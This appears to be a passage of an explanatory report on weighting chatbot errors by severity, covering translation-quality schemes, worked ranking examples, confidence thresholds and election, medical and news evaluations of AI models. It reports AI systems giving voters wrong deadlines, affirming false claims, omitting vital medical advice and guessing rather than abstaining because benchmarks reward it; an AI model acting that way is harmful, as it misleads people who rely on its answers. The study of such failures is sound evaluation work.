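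The European Parliament uses much steeper weights. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets the multipliers at 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, which makes the text unfit for use. The mark for a translation is

$$100 - 100\times\frac{\text{penalty points}}{\text{characters in the sample}}$$

and samples shorter than 1,500 characters count as 1,500. If the error type has a weight of 1, a minor error in a sample of that length costs about 3 marks, a major error costs 10, and a critical error costs all 100. In a short sample, the multiplier therefore works as a veto. In a sample of 15,000 characters, the same critical error costs only 10 marks.

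The automatic metric *TERMJUDGE* (2026), which scores the translation of technical terms, weights its three levels of severity at 1, 3 and 4. This narrow range prevents a few critical errors from dominating a document's score, whereas the Parliament's wider range allows a single critical error to dominate. Each range suits its purpose, since the Parliament has to decide whether a delivered text is usable and *TERMJUDGE* ranks translation systems.

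Even MQM's recommended weights vary by source. Freitag and colleagues cite an MQM specification with weights of 1, 10 and 100. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) gives them as 1, 5 and 10. Across all these schemes, a critical error counts for 4 to 100 times as much as a minor one.

### Two assistants

Suppose that two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions, and no answer contains more than one error.

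| | Minor | Major | Critical | All errors | Points at 1, 5 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 (6%) | 140 |
| Assistant B | 26 | 8 | 6 | 40 (4%) | 216 |

B has the lower error rate, but A has the lower weighted score, 0.14 points per answer against 0.216. If minor and major errors keep weights of 1 and 5 and a critical error has weight $c$, A's total is $90 + 2c$ and B's is $66 + 6c$. The totals are equal at $c = 6$, and A's is lower only when $c$ is higher than that.

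The schemes from translation therefore disagree about which assistant to prefer.

| Weights for minor, major and critical | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (plain count) | 60 | 40 | B |
| 1, 3, 4 | 82 | 74 | B |
| 1, 5, 5 (critical errors count as major) | 100 | 96 | B |
| 1, 5, 10 | 110 | 126 | A |
| 1, 5, 25 | 140 | 216 | A |
| 1, 3, 30 (the Parliament's weights divided by 50) | 134 | 230 | A |
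| 1, 10, 100 | 330 | 706 | A |

Dropping the critical class, as Freitag and colleagues did, is enough to make B the winner.

The figure of 6 is easier to think about than any of the totals. It means that A is the better assistant for anyone who considers one critical error worse than six minor ones. Most people would probably hold that view if the critical errors are false accusations against a religious community and the minor ones are misspelt street names. If an evaluator published the error counts and this threshold, readers could apply their own judgment without having to accept a set of weights.

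### Large weights leave fewer errors to decide the result

A's advantage depends on its having made two critical errors to B's six. If the two assistants were equally prone to such errors, each of the eight would be as likely to come from A as from B, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 29% of the time. By the same reasoning, a split at least as uneven as the 60 to 40 split in all errors would happen only 6% of the time. Weighting therefore bases the comparison on weak evidence instead of fairly strong evidence.

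A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish measures this loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If all weights are equal, the result is the number of errors. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, A's 60 errors give $140^2/1500$, or about 13, and B's 40 errors give $216^2/3976$, or about 12. A's weighted total is therefore about as uncertain, relative to its size, as a plain count of 13 errors. The difference between the totals is 76 points, with a standard error of about 74. If both assistants kept making errors at their current rates, each would have to answer about 3,600 questions before the difference became significant at the usual 5% level.

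Mislabelling adds to the uncertainty, since raters often disagree on severity labels. Changing one error from major to critical, or back, changes a total by 20 points, so four such changes in the wrong direction would reverse the ranking.

Real evaluations also need large samples. Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings per system it would take to reach an expected rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking from their full data. Their estimates were 951 for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, using a scheme without a critical class. Evaluations of the leading models of late 2026 will probably need even more ratings, because testers have fewer critical errors to count when a model makes fewer errors overall.

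### Sensitivity tests on real data

The ranking of the assistants can depend on the weights, because A makes fewer critical errors and B makes fewer errors overall. Several research teams have tested how their own rankings respond to different weights, and the rankings usually change little.

Freitag and colleagues also ranked the translations by the points from major errors alone. In each language pair, this swapped only one pair of neighbours in the full ranking. In the Chinese-to-English data, the weight of a minor error hardly matters because the systems make nearly the same number of minor errors. Points from minor errors range only from 0.74 to 0.82 per segment, while points from major errors range from 2.71 to 5.08.

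Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five commercial simultaneous interpreting systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All of them interpreted two parts of a prepared speech and two of an unscripted interview from English into Chinese. Two expert raters agreed on every error, and Ding counted five minor errors as one major error. Ding chose this ratio after informally asking ten working interpreters, so it is a judgment about effects on listeners, unlike Freitag and colleagues' statistical choice.

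Ding then repeated the ranking with other ratios. The strongest machine, System B, outperformed this many of the 26 people:

| Weighting | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors only | 21 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 minor = 1 major | 22 | 22 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 minor = 1 major | 22 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 minor = 1 major | 22 | 18 | 3 | 6 |

The main finding, that System B does well on the prepared speech and badly on the interview, holds under every weighting. But its rank on the second part of the speech shifts by seven places depending on the weighting. The eight strongest interpreters each left out about ten small details on average. System B left out none but made more major errors of meaning than most of them, so it ranks higher when minor errors count for more. The choice of weighting doesn't affect the conclusion about whether machines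 are competitive, but it may matter to a client choosing between System B and a particular interpreter.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a test that weights questions instead of errors. Each of the benchmark's 150 questions has a weight of 3 if it concerns life and safety, 2 if it concerns compliance and 1 otherwise. Across 97 runs, weighting raised the error rate by about 4% on average. The largest possible increase was 17%, because the weighted rate can be at most the plain rate multiplied by the ratio of the highest weight to the average weight. The weights add up to 386, so the average is 2.57, and 3 divided by 2.57 is 1.17.

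This limit explains why weighting sometimes seems to have little effect. Most questions in that benchmark had high weights, so the weighted and plain rates could not differ much. Dangerous social settings are probably rare in ordinary use. If 1% of questions had a weight of 25 and the rest had a weight of 1, the average weight would be 1.24, and the weighted rate could be up to 20 times the plain one. The small effect in the construction test is therefore poor evidence that context weights would have a small effect.

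*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI agents protect private information, combines several measures into one score. Giving the severity measure half the total weight produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.983 with the original. Emphasising leaks in free text instead produced a correlation of 0.933, but changed the top three models on the public half of the test. Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ at the top, where most buyers look.

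*TERMJUDGE* includes the most thorough test. It compares the metric's ranking of ten sets of biomedical translations with one based on professional annotations, and repeats the comparison for all 4,096 combinations of weights from 1 to 4 across six groups of errors. The error labels stayed the same, so each combination only required recalculating the scores. Giving more weight to grammar around a term reduced agreement with the human ranking the most, from 0.833 to 0.774 on average, where 1 would be perfect. The best competing metric reached 0.815, so a poor choice of weights could move *TERMJUDGE* out of first place. When the three groups whose weights affected agreement most each had a weight of 1, agreement stayed between 0.846 and 0.871 whatever the other three weights were.

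Grammar did the most damage because the language model that labels the errors is bad at recognising grammar errors. In a separate test, it accepted 159 of 219 translations that humans had marked as having a grammar or phrasing error. A large weight multiplies labelling mistakes along with real errors, so weighting by social context would have the same problem if raters cannot reliably identify dangerous settings. The human scores used as the standard were also calculated with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 25, which the developers did not vary. They therefore showed which weights best reproduce a ranking built on MQM's defaults, but did not establish which weights are right.

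In the earlier test by Qian and colleagues, professional translators had marked how well Google Translate preserved the emotion in 5,538 Chinese social media posts. Qian and colleagues scored the posts with four sets of weights, drew pairs of random samples 1,000 times, and measured how similar the rankings in each pair were. The similarity was 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 for each of the other three sets, which had critical weights of 9, 15 and 25. They concluded that 1, 5 and 10 was the most stable set. This result is a weak basis for choosing weights, because even 0.27 is far below 1, the value for identical rankings. Two random samples also contain different posts, so it is unclear which ranks they compared. They also ranked posts translated by a single system, and a stable ranking of posts doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of competing systems.

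### When one model wins under any weights

An evaluator can sometimes compare two models without choosing weights at all. Let $T$ be the number of all errors, $M$ the number of major and critical errors together, and $K$ the number of critical errors. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for minor, major and critical errors, the total is

$$w_1 T + (w_2 - w_1)\,M + (w_3 - w_2)\,K$$

because every error costs at least $w_1$, every major or critical error costs a further $w_2 - w_1$, and every critical error costs $w_3 - w_2$ on top of that. If the weights are positive and increase with severity, all three multipliers are positive. A model therefore wins under every such set of weights if it has no more critical errors than its rival, no more critical and major errors together, and no more errors in total, with fewer on at least one of these counts. Statisticians and economists call this dominance.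 If a model has more errors on any of the three counts, some set of weights makes it lose, because the evaluator can choose weights that make that count matter more than the other two.

A has fewer critical errors than B (2 against 6) and fewer critical and major errors together (10 against 14), but more errors in total (60 against 40), so neither assistant dominates the other. B's weighted total minus A's is $4(w_3 - 6w_1)$, so the ranking again changes at the point where one critical error weighs as much as six minor errors. The weight of a major error makes no difference, because each assistant made eight. If A had made 30 minor errors instead of 50, the assistants would have tied on the total number of errors, and A would have won under any increasing weights.

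The Chinese-to-English translations provide a real example with two classes, major and minor errors. One of the human translations has the fewest points from each class, so it would stay in first place whatever weight Freitag and colleagues had given to major errors.

To use dominance, people only have to agree on which errors are worse, not on how much worse. But it cannot rank every pair of models, and the error counts are still subject to chance. A model that dominates another by one critical error in a thousand answers may well do worse than it on the next test. Dominance also does not settle how to rank different kinds of harm, which Sehat and colleagues leave to each organisation.

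### Caps and tables

A weighted total lets a model make up for a critical error by avoiding 25 minor ones. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can set a cap on critical errors and compare only the models that stay within it. With a cap of three per 1,000 answers, A passes and B fails. With a cap of six, both pass, and B wins because its error rate is lower. With a cap of one, both fail. The evaluator now has to choose a cap instead of deciding how many minor errors equal a critical one, and that choice can also determine the winner.

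Chance also affects whether a model meets a cap. With a cap of three critical errors in a test of 1,000 answers, A would fail about one test in seven if its true rate were two per 1,000, and B would pass about as often if its true rate were six. Proving that critical errors are very rare takes a large test. If a model makes none in 3,000 answers, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about one in 1,000.

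None of these methods takes account of the setting yet. The simplest way to add it is a table with a row for each severity class and a column for each type of setting. The weights in this one are invented:

| | Ordinary setting | Recent violence between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 |
| Major | 5 | 10 |
| Critical | 25 | 100 |

A table is more flexible than a single multiplier for tense settings because it can leave the weight of some errors unchanged. For example, a misspelt street name is no worse in a town that had riots last week. But raters have to choose the row as if the setting were ordinary. If they call an error critical because of the riots, and the evaluator then applies the right-hand column, the riots count twice.

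If all of A's and B's errors occurred in ordinary settings, their totals remain 140 and 216. If one of A's two critical errors occurred in a town with recent violence, A's total rises to 215, one point below B's. If both did, it rises to 290 and B wins, so the ranking now depends on the setting of two errors out of 100.

The weights in this table are also small compared with the differences in harm they represent. In the temple example, the false sentence's expected harm was about 280 times as high for the resident as for the student. If one of A's critical errors had a weight of 280 and the other weights stayed the same, Kish's formula would reduce A's 60 errors to an effective sample of 2. An evaluator therefore has to compromise between weights that reflect the real range of harm and weights that produce a usable score.

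Testers can reduce this problem by including more questions from dangerous settings than ordinary users would ask. Suppose such settings account for 1% of real questions. Testers could draw half the test questions from them, calculate the average points per answer separately for dangerous and ordinary settings, and then weight the two averages by 1% and 99%. This gives testers far more errors from dangerous settings to study, without exaggerating how often those settings arise. Both models must answer the same questions in the same settings, or the comparison will partly reflect which model was used in more dangerous settings.

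### Confidence targets

A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0 on all these scores because it makes no errors. Fixing this requires giving some credit for right answers, which means deciding how many right answers make up for a wrong one. SimpleQA's suggested penalty and the AA-Omniscience index both do this, using the same penalty for every question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the penalty in the question itself. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for saying "I don't know", so a model that wants a high score should always guess. Under their alternative, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. As in SimpleQA's suggested rule, a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer is set at $t/(1-t)$ points.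 If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model does best by following the instruction. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at $t = 0.9$.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on the SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues report that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models hallucinate less, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

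The threshold could rise with the stakes. If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty should be $L$, and solving $L = t/(1-t)$ gives

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With MQM's default weights as penalties, a model should be more than 50% confident before it risks a minor error, 83% before it risks a major one and 96% before it risks a critical one. On the evening of the Southport attack, a wrong answer about the suspect's religion would have been a critical error. A model that could find only rumours should have replied that the police had not released that information.

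Kalai and colleagues call penalties based on real harm the ideal but reject them as impractical, because the right penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users. They think even arbitrary or random thresholds will do, as long as the model is told what they are. Such thresholds can test whether a model adjusts its caution when told to, but not whether it recognises that a question is dangerous. Real users don't attach thresholds to their questions, and someone who asks about a murder suspect may not mention that a crowd is gathering outside the mosque.

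A confidence target has to be set before the model answers, when nobody knows which wrong answer it might give or how harmful it would be. In Southport, for example, the danger depended on which religion a false report named. The penalty for a question should therefore be an average over the likely wrong answers. If a fifth of them would be critical and the rest minor, the average penalty is $0.2 \times 25 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5.8$, and the threshold is about 85%.

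The other complication is that a right answer can also be worth more in a dangerous setting. If $h$ is the harm of a wrong answer and $b$ the benefit of a right one, the threshold is $h/(h+b)$. Suppose a resident asks which streets to avoid during a riot. A wrong answer could send them into the crowd, and a right one could keep them out. If the harm and the benefit are both 25, the threshold is only 50%, the same as for a low-stakes question.

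## Evaluations that count harmful errors separately

Evaluators who don't want to choose weights can report both the share of answers that contain an error and the share that contain an error likely to hurt somebody. Researchers have done this for elections and medicine, and more loosely for news. Breaking both figures down by model lets readers check whether the model with the fewest errors also has the fewest harmful ones.

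### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterm campaign, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned a study of how seven AI products answer voters' questions. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked about 63 close races, using Google's top autocomplete suggestions word for word as their questions. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers.

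Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained wrong or outdated information, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter. The researchers counted an answer as misleading if it could cause someone to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. By that rule, about 42% of the wrong or outdated answers were harmful.

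About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner doesn't break down the 5.9% by product, so the ranking on harmful errors is unknown. ChatGPT would probably still rank ahead of Claude. If 42% of ChatGPT's wrong answers could mislead a voter, Claude would do better on harmful errors only if its share were below 13%. Claude and Copilot could change places more easily. If Copilot's share were 42%, Claude would rank ahead of it with a share below 32%.

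McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR on 2 November, the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic objected that IFPG's researchers had reached Claude partly through an API, the interface that other software uses, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. One of Claude's errors was to give registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which could keep someone from voting.

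In a different test, NPR asked five chatbots for advice on whom to vote for in New York, and four of them produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair criticism of NPR's test, but it doesn't affect the 13.9% figure, because the questions behind that figure came from common searches.

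### Errors in the safe direction

ISD, the group that traced the false name in Southport, published its own election study in September 2026. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions, such as whether the user could vote by mail. The other five were loaded questions based on false or misleading claims.

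For the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled reference answers from official sources. They used a language model to look for discrepancies, and seven analysts then assigned each answer a code.

| Code | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct at the core, but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers could seriously mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. That figure leaves out incomplete answers, although the coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. With incomplete answers included, the harmful share is closer to 29%.

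The 12% also includes errors that would harm few voters. The following examples all come from the study, except for the last column.

| Wrong or outdated answer | Rule for 2026 | What a voter who believed it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Election Day is 4 November | It is 3 November | Arrive a day late |
| Arizona's primary is on 4 August | It is on 21 July | Arrive two weeks late |
| Arizona voters have five business days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature | They have five calendar days | Miss the deadline by up to two days |
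| Pennsylvania can reject a mail ballot just because the envelope has no date | A missing date alone cannot disqualify it | Date the envelope carefully |
| The witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any adult US citizen can be the witness | Look for a witness who meets the old rule |

People who are given a date that is too late can lose their chance to vote. The answers about Pennsylvania and Minnesota describe the law as stricter than it is, so most voters who believed them would only go to unnecessary trouble, though a few might give up. IFPG's rule would partly separate these cases because it is based on what the voter would do, whereas ISD's codes mostly describe what is wrong with the answer.

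The ranking of the ten states depends on which code one counts. Pennsylvania had the largest share of accurate and complete answers, but 16% of its answers were wrong or outdated, against 7% for Georgia. Some of Pennsylvania's errors were on the question about undated envelopes, but without that question its error rate would still be about 12%.

The models' ranking could change too. In English, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of accurate and complete answers, at 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. But 20% of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated. Since the average for all six models was 6%, the other five must have averaged about 3%. DeepSeek would rank lower if outdated answers counted for more than incomplete ones, unless the models with similar scores made many more errors of other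 kinds.

### Spanish-speaking voters

Spanish speakers received about one and a half times as many harmful answers as English speakers, whether harmful answers are defined as those that are wrong or outdated or as those with any fault. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute roughly 64% of the drop in accuracy to answers that were incomplete or unclear rather than wrong. When the question was whether the user could vote by mail, only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English.

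IFPG found another difference when it asked four questions in both languages in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the voting answers were a refusal, an error message or blank, compared with 14% in English. A score that counts only false statements would leave these out. Spanish speakers may also find it harder to check the answers they do get, because only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

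So the same wrong deadline might do more harm in Spanish, because the reader is less likely to discover the mistake. Neither study adjusts for this. Both report error rates by language but judge each error by the same rule in both languages.

### Loaded questions

A wrong deadline mainly harms the person who asked. The loaded questions in ISD's study concern claims that can also harm others, such as the claim that noncitizens vote in large numbers, which could turn a reader against immigrants. A language model coded whether each answer to these questions refuted the claim, took no clear position or affirmed it. The codes also distinguish simple agreement from agreement that adds new false claims or encourages the user to act.

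The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. These affirmations, the worst errors, are too few to compare models on, but the models clearly differed in how often they hedged. Gemini took no clear position in 18% of its answers and Muse Spark in 22% of its English ones, while none of the other four did so in more than 4%.

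Gemini's ranking therefore depends on the kind of harm being measured. It gave far better answers than Grok, Sonnet and DeepSeek on voting procedures, but was more likely than any of them to leave a false claim unrefuted. It might be a better choice for helping first-time voters than for countering rumours against a minority. Hedging is sometimes reasonable, however. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, where officials refused to certify a 2018 congressional race after an operative had collected ballots illegally.

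### How far the election figures hold

De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes, litigation or past controversies, so the error rates they found are probably higher than a national average. They asked each question only once and queried five of the six models through an API. They ran the tests in June 2026, and the models have changed since. In October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials.

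According to CyberScoop, when the nonprofit States United repeated an earlier test in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rate of both models had fallen to zero. But when asked who was running in a primary for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. Fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website, the study's most important measure of usefulness to voters. Omissions like these can disadvantage voters even when an answer contains no false statement, and weighting factual errors does not account for them.

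### The 2024 forerunner

Two years earlier, election officials and other experts at a workshop for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) had already rated five models' answers separately for accuracy, harmfulness, completeness and bias. They judged more than half of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 13% biased. Wrong or incomplete information about who could vote, where, and with what identification contributed to the harm ratings.

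Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports some blatant errors, such as Llama 2, Meta's model, claiming that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States. Other errors were more likely to keep people from voting. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that four of the five models wrongly said Nevada voters could not register in the weeks before the election, though the state has had same-day registration since 2019. Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the workshop, said the wrong answers had scared him.

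If all the harmful answers were also inaccurate, roughly four in five wrong answers in 2024 were harmful, about twice IFPG's share. Models may have become better at avoiding the worst errors, but the experts may also have defined harm more broadly than a lost vote. They also rated bias, and one answer that troubled them was Claude's description of the fraud allegations in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue", which is misleading but doesn't give voters wrong instructions.

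Meta objected that the testers had used the wrong product because, as Quartz quotes the company, Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use for election questions. Anthropic's objection to the 2026 study is similar. Testers could answer both objections by running a sample of questions through the public app and publishing the harmful errors from each version side by side.

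### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

The simplest approach in medicine is to divide false statements into two classes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of clinical notes that language models wrote under 18 experimental configurations. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 191. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning the error could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

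That makes about 84 major hallucinations, or one in every 155 sentences. If the errors occurred independently, a 30-sentence note would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so fewer notes would be affected, with more errors in each.

Most researchers who evaluate medical summaries don't count harmful errors separately. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients from a model's errors.

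### Harm from advice and from silence

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, judge medical advice by what would happen to a particular patient. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means that recommending the action could do severe harm, and 9 means that leaving it out could. Scores of 2 and 8 indicate moderate harm, 3 and 7 indicate mild harm, and 4 to 6 indicate uncertainty.

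Ratings are specific to each case, so the same advice can count as right for one patient and harmful for another. Sending someone to the emergency room is an error for a simple urinary infection but sound advice for the patient with chest tightness in Doshi's test of medical answers. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue a cancer drug after a severe reaction to an infusion of it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions.

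Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and as moderate if they disagreed. Even under this strict rule, 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a score based on false statements would miss. NOHARM also avoids a problem with the weighted scores for factual errors, which give a perfect result to a model that declines every question. Wu and colleagues calculated that a system that recommended nothing would have the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested.

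The benchmark's main score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these as the lowest weights at which small adjustments hardly changed the ranking of models. Like Freitag and colleagues' weights for translation errors, they are based on statistical stability, not evidence about patients. The test compared each set of weights only with similar ones, so it doesn't show how much the ranking would change if every error counted equally.

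NOHARM also treats some factual errors leniently. A model that recommends the right drug at the wrong dose gets half credit, unless the physicians listed that dose as a separate harmful action. A tenfold overdose could therefore earn points. This simplification may be acceptable in a test of whole treatment plans, but an evaluator of factual errors would have to treat the dose as a separate claim.

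The harm is potential because it is estimated as if the reader follows the advice and does nothing else. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, but often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. Some doctors would presumably discard bad suggestions too. A patient reading the same answer alone has less to check it against, so the expected harm may be higher.

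*IatroBench* (2026) shows most clearly that a ranking of models can change with the kind of harm measured. It scores the harm in a model's advice separately from the harm in what the model leaves out. These scores are for four of the six models, and higher scores are worse.

| Model | Harm from advice given | Harm from omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Opus | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
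| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 gave the least harmful advice but left out more important information than Opus or Mistral Large. Mistral Large's advice was the most harmful, slightly worse than Llama's. A cautious model can therefore look safe if testers check only what it says. However, Opus graded the omissions and received the lowest omission score itself, so graders from several companies would make that result more convincing.

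Such tests can only be as large as physicians' time allows, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models to score medical answers on seven dimensions of harm. It also cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, in which 5% to 13% of four models' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe.

### Significant issues in news answers

Evaluations of news answers usually count factual errors together with other faults. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly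 because of its sourcing.

The journalists labeled an issue "significant" if it was severe enough, whether it was a false statement or a missing or misleading source. Gemini therefore ranked last mostly because of its sourcing. An answer that named the right suspect without citing a source and one that named the wrong suspect but cited a newspaper might both count as having a significant issue.

Forum AI's study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok has the same difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, while 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is alarming but gives little information about harm. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of all answers contained at least one factual error, with examples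 ranging from wrong dates to wrong policy details. An answer would count toward that 30% whether it gave the wrong date for a speech or misstated who may claim asylum.

Full Fact tests chatbots daily and scores them separately on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Civic responsibility means that an answer on a question important to democracy is balanced, doesn't amplify misinformation and helps people take part in public life. A model could therefore get a fact about voter ID right and still lose marks for a one-sided answer.

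This criterion depends more on the topic than on the audience. Voter ID and asylum support count as civic questions no matter who asks about them, which makes the scheme easy to apply consistently. But a checker who applied the criterion only to civic questions would miss dangerous errors on other topics, such as the false sentence about the temple. The most consequential errors Full Fact found also involved outdated information. A chatbot that gives last year's rule on a benefit can cost someone money even if its answer is balanced.

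### The same error in different communities

None of these evaluations weights the same error differently in different communities. The election studies come close in some respects, because they check answers against each state's law and report results by language. But they code a wrong deadline in Arizona the same way whether the reader belongs to a group that officials have often turned away from the polls or to one that has never had trouble voting.

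In the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, experts scored eight chatbots' answers for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. The answers covered politically and socially sensitive topics in 15 countries with different political systems and levels of press freedom. These scores can show that a chatbot is less accurate about one country than another, but they don't measure whether an inaccuracy is more dangerous there.

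Medical researchers accept that the harm an error does depends on the reader, but they seldom measure how much. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, notes that wrong information carries different risks for a patient with cognitive impairment than for an adult who understands health information well. Only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations. Kempermann and colleagues' safety ratings, which use profiles of individual users, come closest to a weight that depends on the reader.

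NOHARM's method could be adapted to test how a community affects the harm an error could do. Besides its 100 cases, NOHARM has 1,000 variants in which specialists changed details that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an unrelated item in the medical history. Wu and colleagues used these variants to check whether irrelevant facts affected the models' advice. A test of social context would need variants that change how much harm a claim could do without changing whether it is true. Raters could see the false sentence about the temple twice, first with a description of a peaceful town and then with one of a town where a fight had just broken out at the site. If people from both religious communities rated the harm higher in the second town, and by similar amounts, an evaluator would have a basis for giving the error more weight there.

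## How reliably people and models judge severity

Asking people to rate the same error in a peaceful town and a tense one is useful only if their ratings are reliable. Raters may disagree about how bad an error is, may not know who will read the answer, or may agree with each other and still be wrong about what the error would lead to. These problems need different remedies, and researchers have mostly studied the disagreement.

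### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label alike, but it overstates their agreement when one label is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 errors and decide which are critical.

| | Ben: critical | Ben: not critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: critical** | 4 | 6 |
| **Ana: not critical** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 of the 100. But each of them calls only ten errors critical, so they would agree on most errors even if they picked their ten at random. The chance that both say "critical" would be 0.1 × 0.1, and the chance that both say "not critical" would be 0.9 × 0.9, which add up to 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieve:

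$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.33$$

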